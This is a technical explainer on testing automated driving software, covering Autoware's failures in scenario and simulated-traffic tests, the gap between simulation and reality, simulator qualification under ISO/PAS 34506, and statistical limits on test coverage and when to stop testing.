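Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios, completing every run without a collision, and failed the other eight. The six it passed were the cut-in, following another car, a car drifting over from the next lane, a pedestrian at a crosswalk, a stopped car partly blocking the lane, and a traffic light.

| Situation | Runs with a collision | What Autoware did in those runs |
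|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 78 of 99 (79%) | Braked late and too gently |
| An oncoming car drifts into its lane | 109 of 153 (71%) | Never steered aside |
| Another car turns left across its path | 165 of 297 (56%) | Mostly braked about 2 seconds late or not at all |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 102 of 222 (46%) | Barely braked |
| Autoware turns right into traffic | 36 of 111 (32%) | Left most of its braking to the last second |
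| Autoware joins a roundabout | 8 of 120 (7%) | Braked promptly but too gently |
| Another car turns right in front of it | 6 of 216 (3%) | Did not brake |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 7 of 273 (3%) | Braked promptly but too gently |

The difficulty grades help to explain these failures. Away from crosswalks, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 33 of 45 high-risk runs and in 21 of 27 low-risk ones. Since the easy cases were no safer than the hard ones, the software seems to lack any ability to handle pedestrians there. At crosswalks it hit nobody in 150 runs. It had the pedestrian's true position in both scenarios, so the fault is probably in how it predicts what pedestrians will do.

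When joining a roundabout, by contrast, Autoware reacted within 0.6 seconds in every run that ended in a collision. It crashed only when it needed to brake at more than 3.4 m/s², and it averaged less than 3 m/s² in those runs. An engineer could start fixing this failure by allowing harder braking, but that would do little to protect a pedestrian whom the software doesn't expect to cross.

Some failures did not occur in every run. In one case where another car turned right in front of Autoware, only one of three runs ended in a collision. If a case causes a crash a third of the time, there is about a 30% chance that three runs will all finish without one.

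A pass did not always mean good driving either. In a third of the runs with a stopped car partly blocking the lane, Autoware drove past without stopping, once with only 24 cm to spare. At the traffic light, all 98 of its stops were past the stop line, by up to 1.6 m. The traffic light scenario has no other road users, so Autoware could hardly have failed it under a rule that counts only collisions.

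The rule can also make a failure look less serious. Of the 44 runs in which Autoware avoided the oncoming car, 24 ended before the two vehicles met. Excluding those 24 runs raises the collision rate from 71% to 84%.

### Simulated drivers who overlook a neighbour

In the stochastic environment, Autoware drove laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has three roundabouts and six intersections with traffic lights. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator that generated the traffic. The simulator builds on SUMO, and its background vehicles respond to the tested car and to one another.

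Most of the time, these vehicles follow ordinary driving rules. Liu and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the study, from May 2025, that they used the Intelligent Driver Model with parameters fitted to recorded driving. Because such rules are designed to avoid crashes, the team also gave each vehicle a small probability, at each time step, of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The vehicle may then change lanes into the car it has overlooked, or pull out in front of it at the roundabout.

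The team then had to decide how often each kind of mistake should happen. Liu and colleagues estimate how much each error contributes to each type of crash, and look for multipliers that bring the simulated crashes as close as possible to the recorded ones:

simulated crashes of type k = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ × Iᵢ

Here Aₖᵢ is the number of type k crashes that error i currently causes, and Iᵢ is the multiplier for that error. Each multiplier must lie between 0.5 and 2.

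Suppose that overlooking the car ahead causes 8 rear-end crashes and 1 angle crash over some distance, while overlooking crossing traffic causes 2 angle crashes. The records show 4 rear-end and 6.5 angle crashes over the same distance. Halving the first error gives the right number of rear-end crashes and leaves 0.5 angle crashes. The second error would have to triple to cause the other 6, but the limit allows it only to double, which gives 4 angle crashes. The limit is needed because crashes rise in proportion to errors only over a small range. The team would then run the simulation again and recalculate. In the second round, multiplying the second error by 1.5 raises those 4 angle crashes to 6, which matches the records.

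After this tuning, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues present the agreement as confirming that the traffic is realistic, but it is not independent evidence. The May 2025 version states that they had calibrated the error probabilities to match the recorded rate, types and locations of crashes.

The causes of the crashes are also uncertain. The team cites a US crash investigation that attributed 41% of crashes to recognition errors, such as inattention, and 33% to decision errors. The simulated drivers make mistakes only by overlooking something. Unlike a driver who has overlooked Autoware, one who sees it but misjudges its speed may still brake or swerve at the last moment.

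### Making the dangerous moves more frequent

Simulated drivers who crash three times in a million miles rarely endanger Autoware, so the team used importance sampling. At each time step, the software takes each background vehicle, multiplies the probability of every possible move by the chance that the move would lead to a collision with Autoware, and adds up the results. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and its dangerous moves become up to 3,000 times as likely, while the other vehicles drive normally.

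The May 2025 version describes upper limits on this increase of 10% for collisions at intersections and 1% elsewhere. For example, a move with a natural probability of one in a million would rise to 0.3%, and a crash that followed would count as 1/3,000 of a crash, before corrections for the other time steps. At an intersection, a move with a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 would rise to 10% instead of 30% because of the limit, so the crash would count as 1/1,000.

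To estimate the chance of a collision, the software uses a model of a human driver in place of Autoware. This works when the model and Autoware would have trouble in the same situations. If another car enters the roundabout with enough room for a human to brake comfortably, the software estimates a low risk and doesn't make the move more common than it naturally is, even though Autoware may not brake. Crashes of this kind are rare in the test and each has a large weight, so a few more or fewer could change the estimated crash rate.

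The team ran about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers. The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

### What each half found

Autoware had trouble with cars entering roundabouts in both kinds of environment. In the simulated traffic, it did not slow down for an aggressive driver who was about to enter, apparently because it had the right of way. It responded only once the other car was in its path, which led to several crashes. In the hand-designed tests, Autoware had 102 collisions with a car joining the roundabout. It began to brake within 1.5 seconds in 82 of them, but in nearly all of those 82 its average braking was no more than 0.5 m/s². In six other collisions, Autoware reached the merging point first, then braked almost to a standstill, and the other car hit it from behind.

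A freeze at a small roundabout appeared only in the simulated traffic. When an entering car strayed slightly towards Autoware's car, Autoware planned a new path around it, hit an unknown error and stayed where it was. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues argue that scenario tests would be unlikely to find such a fault. Autoware's developers fixed it after learning of it.

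The argument is right about the exact position. The 74 hand-designed cases of a car joining a roundabout varied that car's speed and Autoware's distance from the merging point, but not how far that car strayed sideways. But the tests would have missed the freeze even if they had varied this, because each one ended as soon as a collision had happened or was no longer possible. Autoware could have avoided the crash, never moved again and still passed. A tester could fix this by also requiring Autoware to complete the manoeuvre.

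The random traffic also revealed that Autoware could stop in the middle of an intersection on a green light. It was giving way to a car stopped by a red light on the crossing road, because its predictions ignored traffic signals. The hand-designed traffic-light scenario could not show this problem because it had no crossing car. However, Autoware's manual already listed the limitation, so anyone who had read it could have written a test without random traffic.

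Longer runs can also include a chain of events that a short scenario would split up. Sun and colleagues describe a lap in which a car cut in and Autoware braked to a complete stop. The other car drove away, Autoware accelerated very slowly, and the driver behind ran into it. The hand-designed cut-in scenario had no car behind Autoware. Autoware passed that test, although the team judged its response too cautious in 81% of the runs. The caution scores were a warning of this crash, but they did not count towards passing.

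The worst result in the study came from the hand-designed tests, where Autoware had a 79% collision rate with pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The crashes that Liu and colleagues describe from the simulated traffic are all between vehicles, so a reader of those results alone would not learn of this problem. However, the 79% rate doesn't show how much such collisions would add to the crash rate per mile. To measure that, the traffic simulation would need pedestrians who step into the road as often as real ones do.

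### How much worse than a human driver?

The figure of 1,000 compares two rates that may cover different kinds of crashes. The simulation counts every contact, including contacts at a speed difference below 5 mph. The human rate comes from official crash records, which leave out many unreported minor bumps. The IIHS found that 22% of real automated vehicles' crashes were severe enough to report. If the same share applied to Autoware, its comparable rate would be 0.66 crashes per thousand miles, or 220 times the human rate.

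The two rates may also treat two-car crashes differently. Autoware's rate includes every crash it is involved in. If the Michigan figure is total crashes divided by the miles all vehicles drove, a two-car crash counts once, although it involved two drivers. Counting each crash once per driver would nearly double the human rate and reduce the ratio to about 110.

Even after these rough corrections, Autoware does far worse than human drivers. The corrections would matter much more for a better system. A car exactly as safe as a human driver could appear about nine times worse if the tester made both mistakes.

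The counting problem could also affect the traffic. If the team counted every contact between simulated human drivers and tuned the total to match reported crashes, it made those drivers too careful, and Autoware encountered too few of their mistakes. The choice of road could have a similar effect, because the team took its target rate from Michigan crash data, while the Mcity route has many intersections and roundabouts in a short distance. Most of the recorded crashes happened at intersections, so real drivers would probably crash more often per mile on a route like this. Bypassing perception also removes a possible cause of crashes. All three problems would make 3.01 an underestimate.

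The statistical uncertainty is harder to judge, because the text of the study gives neither a margin of error for the rate nor the weights of the crashes. Even if the estimate were only as precise as one based on ten equally weighted crashes, its 95% range would be roughly 1.4 to 5.5 per thousand miles, and the lower end would still be more than 400 times the recorded human rate.

An earlier estimate also shows the uncertainty. In March 2025, Sun and colleagues reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware, from about 6,000 laps. They compared this with a human rate of 1.86 per million miles and concluded that Autoware was about 2,000 times worse. The later estimate is 1,000 times, mostly because it uses a different human rate.

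Both estimates took 936 hours of computing, which suggests that they come from the same runs, yet the later one includes about 2,500 fewer laps. The papers don't explain the difference. The May 2025 version mentions that the team excluded laps in which the simulation or Autoware behaved abnormally, for example when Autoware got stuck, and this might account for the missing laps. If so, the published rate describes only the laps that Autoware was able to drive normally.

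A test without importance sampling would settle much of this. At 3 crashes per thousand miles, about 33,000 simulated miles would produce 100 equally weighted crashes. That would take a lot of computation but is possible, whereas a car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce as many.

### The same scenarios in May 2025

In May 2025, Autoware also passed 6 of the 14 scenarios, though not the same six as in October 2026. Six is the figure in the abstract and the results, but the introduction gives eight. The table shows how many cases led to at least one collision in each version.

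| Situation | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0 of 36 |
| A car drifts over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0 of 36 |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 5 of 91 |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Another car turns right in front of it | 39 of 72 | 3 of 72 |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 26 of 33 |

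Between the two versions, the team changed how it selected cases, and the number of cases changed in several scenarios. The October papers don't say whether the software or the start of each test also changed, so the reason for the differences in results is unclear. These differences are large enough that a single pass or fail is weak evidence about a skill. The result for pedestrians is more convincing because it was the same in both versions.

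The share of local crashes that the scenarios match also fell, from 71.5% to 63.3%, although both versions cite the same county report. The crash rate, however, was 3.01 per thousand miles in both versions, with the same number of laps and hours, so the October figure appears to be the original result republished, not a second measurement that confirms it.

### On the test track

The team also tried both methods with real cars at Mcity. In the hand-designed tests, a Tesla Model 3 ran version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software and used its own sensors. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car that turned left across the Tesla's path and a dummy child that crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five in each scenario.

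Ten passes are weak evidence of safety, since a car that fails one such case in ten would still pass all ten 35% of the time. They do suggest the scenarios are manageable. If the cases were as hard as Autoware's, a car with Autoware's collision rates would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of avoiding the child all five times, and about a 1 in 60 chance of avoiding the turning car all five times.

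For the stochastic tests, Autoware drove a real Lincoln around the empty track while its computer received the positions of simulated traffic. The crashes resembled those in the full simulation. In one, a simulated car ran a red light, and Autoware slowed down but still hit it. Because the Lincoln's brakes and steering were real, the crashes are unlikely to result from how the simulator models the vehicle. However, the drivers around it were still simulated, and the testers again bypassed perception.

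## Checking the simulator against the real world

To learn whether a simulated result would hold on the road, a tester has to run the same test in simulation and in reality and compare the results. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) describe two ways simulation can mislead in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies. One is false confidence, when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, which can let a dangerous fault reach the road. The other is a false alarm, when the system fails in simulation but passes in reality, and engineers go looking for a fault it does not have.

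### How high agreement can hide missed failures

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 test cases both in a simulator and on a track, with these invented results:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 12 (false alarms) | 14 |
| Passes in simulation | 8 (false confidence) | 978 | 986 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The simulated and real results agree in 980 of 1,000 cases, or 98%, but the simulation misses eight of the ten real failures. A tester who predicted a pass every time would be right in 99% of cases.

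The table's low real-world failure rate for cases that passed in simulation is just as misleading. In reality, 0.8% of them failed, but the rate for all cases was only 1%, so a simulated pass hardly reduces the chance of a real failure.

Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to report all four counts. A tester can reduce false confidence with a stricter pass rule, such as requiring the simulated car to stay 1 m clear of everything instead of just avoiding contact. This usually causes more false alarms.

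### What can differ

A simulated run can differ from the matching real one in several ways, and how much each one matters depends on what the tester is checking. The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed in their July 2026 study said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

| What differs | Example | When testing planning | When testing perception |
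|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Real surfaces reflect light differently | Unimportant if the planner receives true positions | Critical |
| Vehicle motion | The real car brakes less sharply | Critical | Matters mainly because it changes what the sensors see |
| Timing | The car's own computer responds later | Critical | Matters if late or dropped images delay detection |
| Behaviour of others | A real driver gives way sooner | Critical | Matters if it changes which objects are visible |

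Even a critical difference between the simulator and the real world may not change the result of a given test. In the earlier cut-in example, the car needed a 15 m gap at a closing speed of 10 m/s. If the real car takes 0.1 seconds longer to react than the simulated one, it needs 16 m. The car would then pass in simulation but crash on the road if the gap were 15.5 m, and would pass in both if it were 30 m.

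The driving software can also differ between the simulator and the car. One practitioner told Song and colleagues that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on the car's smaller computer. A simulation that runs the original network would not show this change.

Repeated runs of the same test may give different results, even within one simulator. If a single simulated run passes and a single real run fails, the tester cannot tell whether the simulator is wrong or the system fails only some of the time. Repeating both runs helps the tester distinguish between these explanations.

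### Simulated tests repeated on a track

An early comparison shows how hard such results can be to interpret. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and used it to choose track tests for a real car running Baidu Apollo. In each test, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's centre.

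About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose two unsafe cases and five safe ones and ran them 23 times on the track with a dummy pedestrian.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

The simulation led the team to real failures, including a run in which the car hit the dummy. The three apparent false alarms are less clear-cut, because other runs of the same two cases were unsafe. In another run of the case that produced the collision, the car and the dummy stayed more than 6 m apart.

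In the one instance of false confidence, a near miss, the car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track.

Because almost all the simulated cases were safe, even one unsafe run in 15 could mean that the simulator missed most of the real failures. If the track results applied to all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the roughly 26 that failed in simulation would be unsafe in reality, as would about 85 of those that passed. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs came from cases that the team had chosen for being close to failure. It is also very uncertain, since one unsafe run in 15 is consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%.

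Fremont and colleagues also compared the car's simulated and real paths. For four of the track runs, they entered the pedestrian's actual movements into the simulator and ran it five times. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 0.9 to 1.4 on average, on a scale where a constant 1 m offset scores 1. The simulated paths differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4, so random variation between runs does not explain most of the mismatch. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model the effect of a slight uphill slope.

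### Four ways to test one small car

A more recent experiment traced such disagreements to their causes. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small-scale car around indoor tracks with obstacles. They then repeated the tests in three other ways:

- **Software only:** The simulator provides both the car's motion and its sensor data.
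- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** A real car moves around the track, but its driving software receives simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** A real car uses its own sensors, and the testers insert simulated objects into the sensor data.

The team tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on real camera images, that turned each image directly into driving commands. The other detected obstacles from depth measurements and planned a path around them. Both completed every run on an easy track. The table shows how many runs on the harder tracks ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane.

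| System and track | Real | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-based system, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-based system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

With the easy track included, the car failed in 7 of 29 real runs and 5 of 29 software-only runs. The totals are similar, but the software-only runs reproduced none of the seven real failures, and all five simulated failures were false alarms.

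To find out why the depth-based system failed on the hard track, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures had come from perception. The Autoware tests bypassed perception, so they could not have revealed such failures.

The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one, with a 45% smaller turning radius for the same left-turn commands. Yet when the planner knew where the obstacles were, the simulated and real paths differed by only about 0.25 m, presumably because the controller kept correcting the steering. The camera network still failed every vehicle-in-the-loop run on the hard track, which used a real car but simulated images.

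Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every setup, but each setup had only three to eight runs. It also requires a physical car and a track, so testers cannot run thousands of cases at once. The researchers acknowledge that their small car, simple tracks and imperfect graphics may have made the differences between simulation and reality larger than they would be in industrial testing.

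### What studies of the reality gap measure

Few studies check whether simulated and real tests give the same result. In the October 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 132 of the 235 studies directly compared simulation with reality. The most common measurements, reported in 107 of the 235, concerned sensors and perception, such as how closely a simulated image resembled a real one. Thirty-four studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail rates or how often a human had to take over.

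The figure of eight is probably a slight undercount, because the survey lists Fremont and colleagues' track tests under collisions instead. Still, most of the evidence doesn't show whether a mismatch between the simulator and the real world would change a test result. A small timing error can turn a pass into a crash, and more realistic images may not change what the car does. Outsiders would often struggle to check this themselves, because 188 of the studies reported no publicly available code, data or other material.

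### How to qualify a simulator

Qualifying a simulator means showing that it is accurate enough for a particular use, such as deciding whether new planning software can handle cut-ins on dry motorways.

1. **State the purpose.** Finding failures, comparing software versions, deciding whether a car passes and estimating a failure probability all require different evidence. A simulator in which every car brakes 10% too weakly might still rank two versions correctly, but it would fail some cars that should pass.
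2. **Choose matched runs.** The team stages cut-ins on a track, some routine and some close to the limit, and repeats each one. It then enters the gaps and speeds that actually occurred into the simulator, because they will differ slightly from the plan. None of these runs should be ones that the team used to tune the simulator.
3. **Compare outcomes and trajectories.** The four counts show how often the results agree, and the trajectories help to show why. A real car might avoid a crash by braking early while the simulated one avoids it by braking impossibly hard.
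4. **Set a tolerance.** Before seeing the results, the team decides how large an error it can accept without making the wrong decision.
5. **Limit the claim to the range checked.** Matched runs on a dry road at closing speeds up to 10 m/s do not qualify the simulator for rain or for 20 m/s. After a change to the simulator, the sensors or the driving software, the team has to check which of its earlier comparisons still apply.

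The team can also use the tolerance to decide which simulated passes to trust. Suppose that in matched runs the simulated car stops an average of 0.2 m farther from the other vehicle than the real car does, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the simulated car stops with 0.5 m to spare, the real one would have 0.3 m on average and, if the errors follow a normal distribution, about a 16% chance of a collision. With 1.1 m to spare in simulation, the chance would be about 1 in 740. The team could treat any simulated pass with less than 1.1 m to spare as unresolved and repeat it on the track. However, the 1 in 740 estimate depends on the tail of the distribution, and a few dozen matched runs cannot confirm the tail's shape.

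Real runs vary too, which limits how closely any simulator can match them. In one of Fremont and colleagues' test cases, the closest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five track runs. Part of the variation may have come from the crew, who started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

Assessment bodies already use parts of this procedure. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any claim that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, combines checks of the simulation with physical tests. It allows idealised perception in the simulation, so a good virtual result does not show that the car would have detected the hazard.

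### An international standard

In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, there was previously no internationally agreed way to judge whether a simulator was trustworthy. Manufacturers can use the standard to support their evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185, though the regulation's own requirements still apply.

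The standard provides for qualification at three levels: the performance of the simulation environment, the process of developing it, and its use. All three matter because a simulator can be sound at one level but not at another. Matched runs provide evidence about performance, but if developers later change the tyre model without recording it, others will not know that the old comparisons no longer apply. Even an accurate, well-documented simulator can give false confidence if the team has checked it only for planning and an engineer uses it to test perception.

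The project's two leaders, Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, had worked on the problem before. In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, they and their colleagues developed a qualification procedure based on the operating domain and the purpose of the test, and checked it against track tests at Transport Canada's test centre.

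### Why rare failures are harder to check

Matched runs can validate ordinary behaviour fairly quickly because every run provides information about braking, steering and distances. But only a run that fails in reality can show whether the simulator reproduces real failures. If failures occur once in a million runs, 1,000 matched runs will almost certainly contain none, so the simulator could agree with reality in every run even if it cannot reproduce any failure.

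Testers can save track time by repeating only the cases that failed in simulation. This shows how many of those failures are false alarms, but it cannot reveal cases that passed in simulation and would fail in reality. To look for those, the team also has to run simulated passes on the track. By the 3/r rule, showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulated passes would fail in reality takes about 30,000 randomly chosen runs without a failure. Fremont and colleagues needed half a day for about 25 runs, after eight people had spent another half day setting up. At 50 runs a day, 30,000 runs would take 600 days.

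A team can instead start with real failures, such as recorded crashes, and check whether the simulator reproduces them. This tests directly for false confidence, but usually with few examples. A simulator that misses a quarter of real failures would still reproduce all ten failures in a sample about 6% of the time. The next version of the software may also fail in different ways from those recorded.

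Matched runs can also improve an estimate of the real failure rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, which does this with a statistical technique called control variates. The tester measures the failure rate in a few real runs, then adjusts it using the matching simulated runs and a much larger set of simulations. With enough simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results. In the invented table of 1,000 cases, ρ is only 0.16 despite the 98% agreement, so the adjustment would cut the variance by less than 3%.

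A team can also validate the parts of a rare failure separately. Hard braking and missed detections are each much more common than a crash that involves both, so the team can collect matched runs for each. But the parts may affect each other. For example, if hard braking tilts the car's camera towards the road, the car may be more likely to miss a pedestrian. A simulator could pass a braking test and a separate detection test without reproducing this effect.

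## Deciding whether the tests cover enough

Even with an accurate simulator, a team has to decide when it has tested enough. Running every case in its plan doesn't show how much of real driving those cases represent.

### Three kinds of coverage

Engineers use the word "coverage" for three different measurements:

- **List coverage** is the share of the written scenarios that the team has run.
- **Parameter coverage** is the share of the parameter space, such as the combinations of gap and closing speed in a cut-in, that lies close to a case the team has run.
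- **Exposure coverage** is the share of actual driving in the operating domain that the tests represent.

Suppose a team writes 20 scenarios with 50 test cases each and runs all 1,000 cases in dry daylight. Its list coverage is 100%. The team then compares the tests with 10,000 interactions recorded at random times and places in the operating domain. Of these interactions, 8,000 match one of the 20 scenarios, 5,500 also happened in dry daylight, and 4,400 met both conditions and had speeds and distances within the tested ranges. Exposure coverage is only 44%.

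Parameter coverage depends on how finely the team divides each range. For cut-ins with gaps up to 50 m and closing speeds up to 15 m/s, cells of 10 m by 3 m/s make a grid of 25, which 25 runs can fill. With cells of 1 m by 1 m/s, the same runs fill 25 of 750 cells, or about 3%. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) gives this arbitrariness as one reason coverage is a poor guide to when to stop testing.

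### Adding up the risk

Zhao and colleagues calculate the chance that the system under test fails in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. They divide driving into types of scenario and add up the risk from each. Their types fill the whole operating domain, so a tester with an incomplete list needs an extra term:

P_fail = Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ + p₀f₀

Here pᵢ is the share of interactions that belong to type i, and fᵢ is the chance that the system fails in an interaction of that type. The last term covers all unlisted types in the same way. The figures below are invented.

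| Type | Share of interactions | Failures per million of this type | Failures per million interactions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 70% | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Cut-ins | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Turns at junctions | 9.7% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Unlisted types | 0.3% | Unknown | Unknown |

The listed types contribute about 0.27 failures per million interactions. If the target is one per million, the unlisted types can contribute at most 0.73, so the system can fail in at most about 1 in 4,100 interactions of those types.

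The formula also shows how many runs each type needs. Suppose the team wants each type to contribute less than 0.1 failures per million interactions. If a type makes up half of all interactions, the system must fail less than 0.2 times per million interactions of that type. By the 3/r rule, showing this takes 15 million runs without a failure. A type that makes up 0.1% of interactions needs only 30,000. In both cases, the team has to draw the parameters at their real-world frequencies or correct for the difference with importance sampling.

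### Types that nobody has recorded

A tester can estimate p₀ with the Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

p₀ ≈ number of types recorded exactly once / number of interactions recorded

If 30 types appear only once in 10,000 recorded interactions, the chance that the next interaction is of a new type is about 30/10,000, or 0.3%. This is because a tester who picks one recorded interaction at random has a 0.3% chance of picking one whose type doesn't appear among the other 9,999. The next interaction on the road is compared with 10,000 recorded interactions instead of 9,999, so its chance of being a new type is almost the same.

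At this rate, a million interactions would include about 3,000 of unrecorded types. To meet a target of one failure per million, the system could fail in at most 1 in 3,000 of these, even if it never failed in the recorded types. The tester can conclude that the recorded types account for about 99.7% of interactions, but cannot tell whether the system meets the target, because the rule gives no information about f₀.

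The 30 types that appeared once can serve as rough stand-ins for the unrecorded ones, provided the developers have not tuned the system to them. If the system passes a test of each, its failure rate in such types is below about 10% by the 3/r rule. That could still mean up to 300 failures per million interactions, 300 times the target. Alternatively, the tester could try to show that unlisted types are too rare to matter. Showing that they make up less than one in a million interactions would take about 3 million new recordings with no unlisted types among them.

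The 0.3% estimate is uncertain. If another 15 types appeared exactly twice, its 95% range would be about 0.15% to 0.45%. This range is valid only if the recordings are a random sample of the operating domain, so 10,000 interactions from one street would not be enough.

The result also depends on how the team defines a type. If "debris on the road" is a single type, p₀ will be lower than if ladders, mattresses and tyres are separate types. But with the broader definition, stopping for a mattress counts as evidence that the car will stop for a ladder, which its sensors may not detect as easily. The team should define the types before it starts counting.

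### Does scenario testing have a statistical foundation?

Zhao and colleagues argue that current scenario-based testing has no rigorous way to determine when to stop testing, how much risk remains or how simulator errors affect the result. They also question whether scenario-based testing always improves safety more than driving at random. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults without making the product much safer.

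The two methods can be compared using a model adapted from software testing. In the model's simplest form, the system has one fault, which the team removes if any test reveals it. Suppose the fault causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000 interactions and the team has time for 10,000 tests. The team can draw the tests at random from real driving or run 500 tests of each of 20 scenario types. The table shows the chance that the fault remains after testing if it affects only one scenario type.

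| Share of driving in the affected type | 10,000 random tests | 500 tests of each type |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 37% | 37% |
| 50% | 37% | 90% |

Scenario testing does better than random testing when the affected type is rarer than 1 in 20, because the team tests it more often than it would come up at random. When the type is common, the team runs too many of its tests on other types. If the type isn't on the list, scenario testing can't find the fault, but random testing still has a 63% chance of finding it. In the model, a repair is assumed to remove the whole fault and add no new one, which was not true of the TCAS corrections.

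To deal with simulator errors, Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether the simulated failure rate is within a set tolerance of the real one, at a stated confidence level. In their invented example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses, or 3.4%, and 2,000 simulated ones produce 58, or 2.9%. The simulator passes with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. From another 50,000 simulated runs, they then estimate with 90% confidence that the real near-miss rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%.

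The 500 road scenarios alone would give a narrower range, about 2.1% to 4.7%, at the same confidence level, so the simulation adds nothing to the estimate at this tolerance. Zhao and colleagues note that a smaller tolerance would help, but confirming it would take more real runs, and millions of them for failures that happen once in a million interactions. They leave such rare failures to future work.

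They conclude that when to stop testing should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. A team could set a target before testing, calculate an upper limit for each term in the sum, and stop when the limits add up to less than the target.

The team also has to account for failed batches of tests. Suppose it changes the software after each failure, starts a new batch, and stops when a batch has no failures. If the changes don't improve the software and each batch has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the team has about an even chance of seeing a pass within 14 batches. An assessor therefore needs to know about every batch, including the failed ones.

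### The case for a catalogue

Structured scenario catalogues can be useful without providing a failure probability. Liu and colleagues compare theirs to a driving-licence test, which checks basic skills but doesn't estimate how often the candidate will crash. A regulator can find out in a few dozen runs whether a car repeatedly hits pedestrians in easy cases, and if it does, has reason to reject it whatever its average crash rate. Liu and colleagues agree that predefined scenarios are not enough on their own.

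Liu and colleagues add cases to their catalogue until their calculated confidence that no failure remains exceeds a chosen level. In the cut-in example, they assume with probability 1 that no failure is hidden close to a passed case. The confidence depends on this assumption, which passing the cases does not confirm. The calculation also weights cases by difficulty instead of by how often they occur, so the confidence level can't be converted into a crash rate.

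A licence test works for people largely because their skills carry over to new situations. Someone who stops for a pedestrian at a crosswalk will almost certainly try to stop for one elsewhere. Autoware hit no pedestrians at crosswalks but hit the pedestrian in most runs elsewhere. A catalogue for software therefore needs separate tests for many skills that an examiner could take for granted in a person. Testers can check how well skills carry over by keeping some scenarios secret from the developers.

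### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

Liu and colleagues claim that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour, citing Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). The article's text doesn't state that figure. It reports that about 5% of the crashes happened near work zones or earlier incidents, and that 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both leaves about 93%, which may be how Liu and colleagues got their figure.

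If so, "ordinary" includes bad weather. About 11% of the crashes happened in rain, so counting rain as unusual would reduce the ordinary share to 89% at most. The 1.8% is also a doubtful measure of dangerous behaviour, because a crash report is unlikely to describe software as inattentive. In 79% of rear-end crashes between a human-driven car and a highly automated one, the human-driven car hit the automated one from behind, and some of those drivers had presumably made a mistake.

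The data also cover more than driverless cars. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. Even among the highly automated vehicles that hit a human-driven car from behind, 72% were under manual control at the time.

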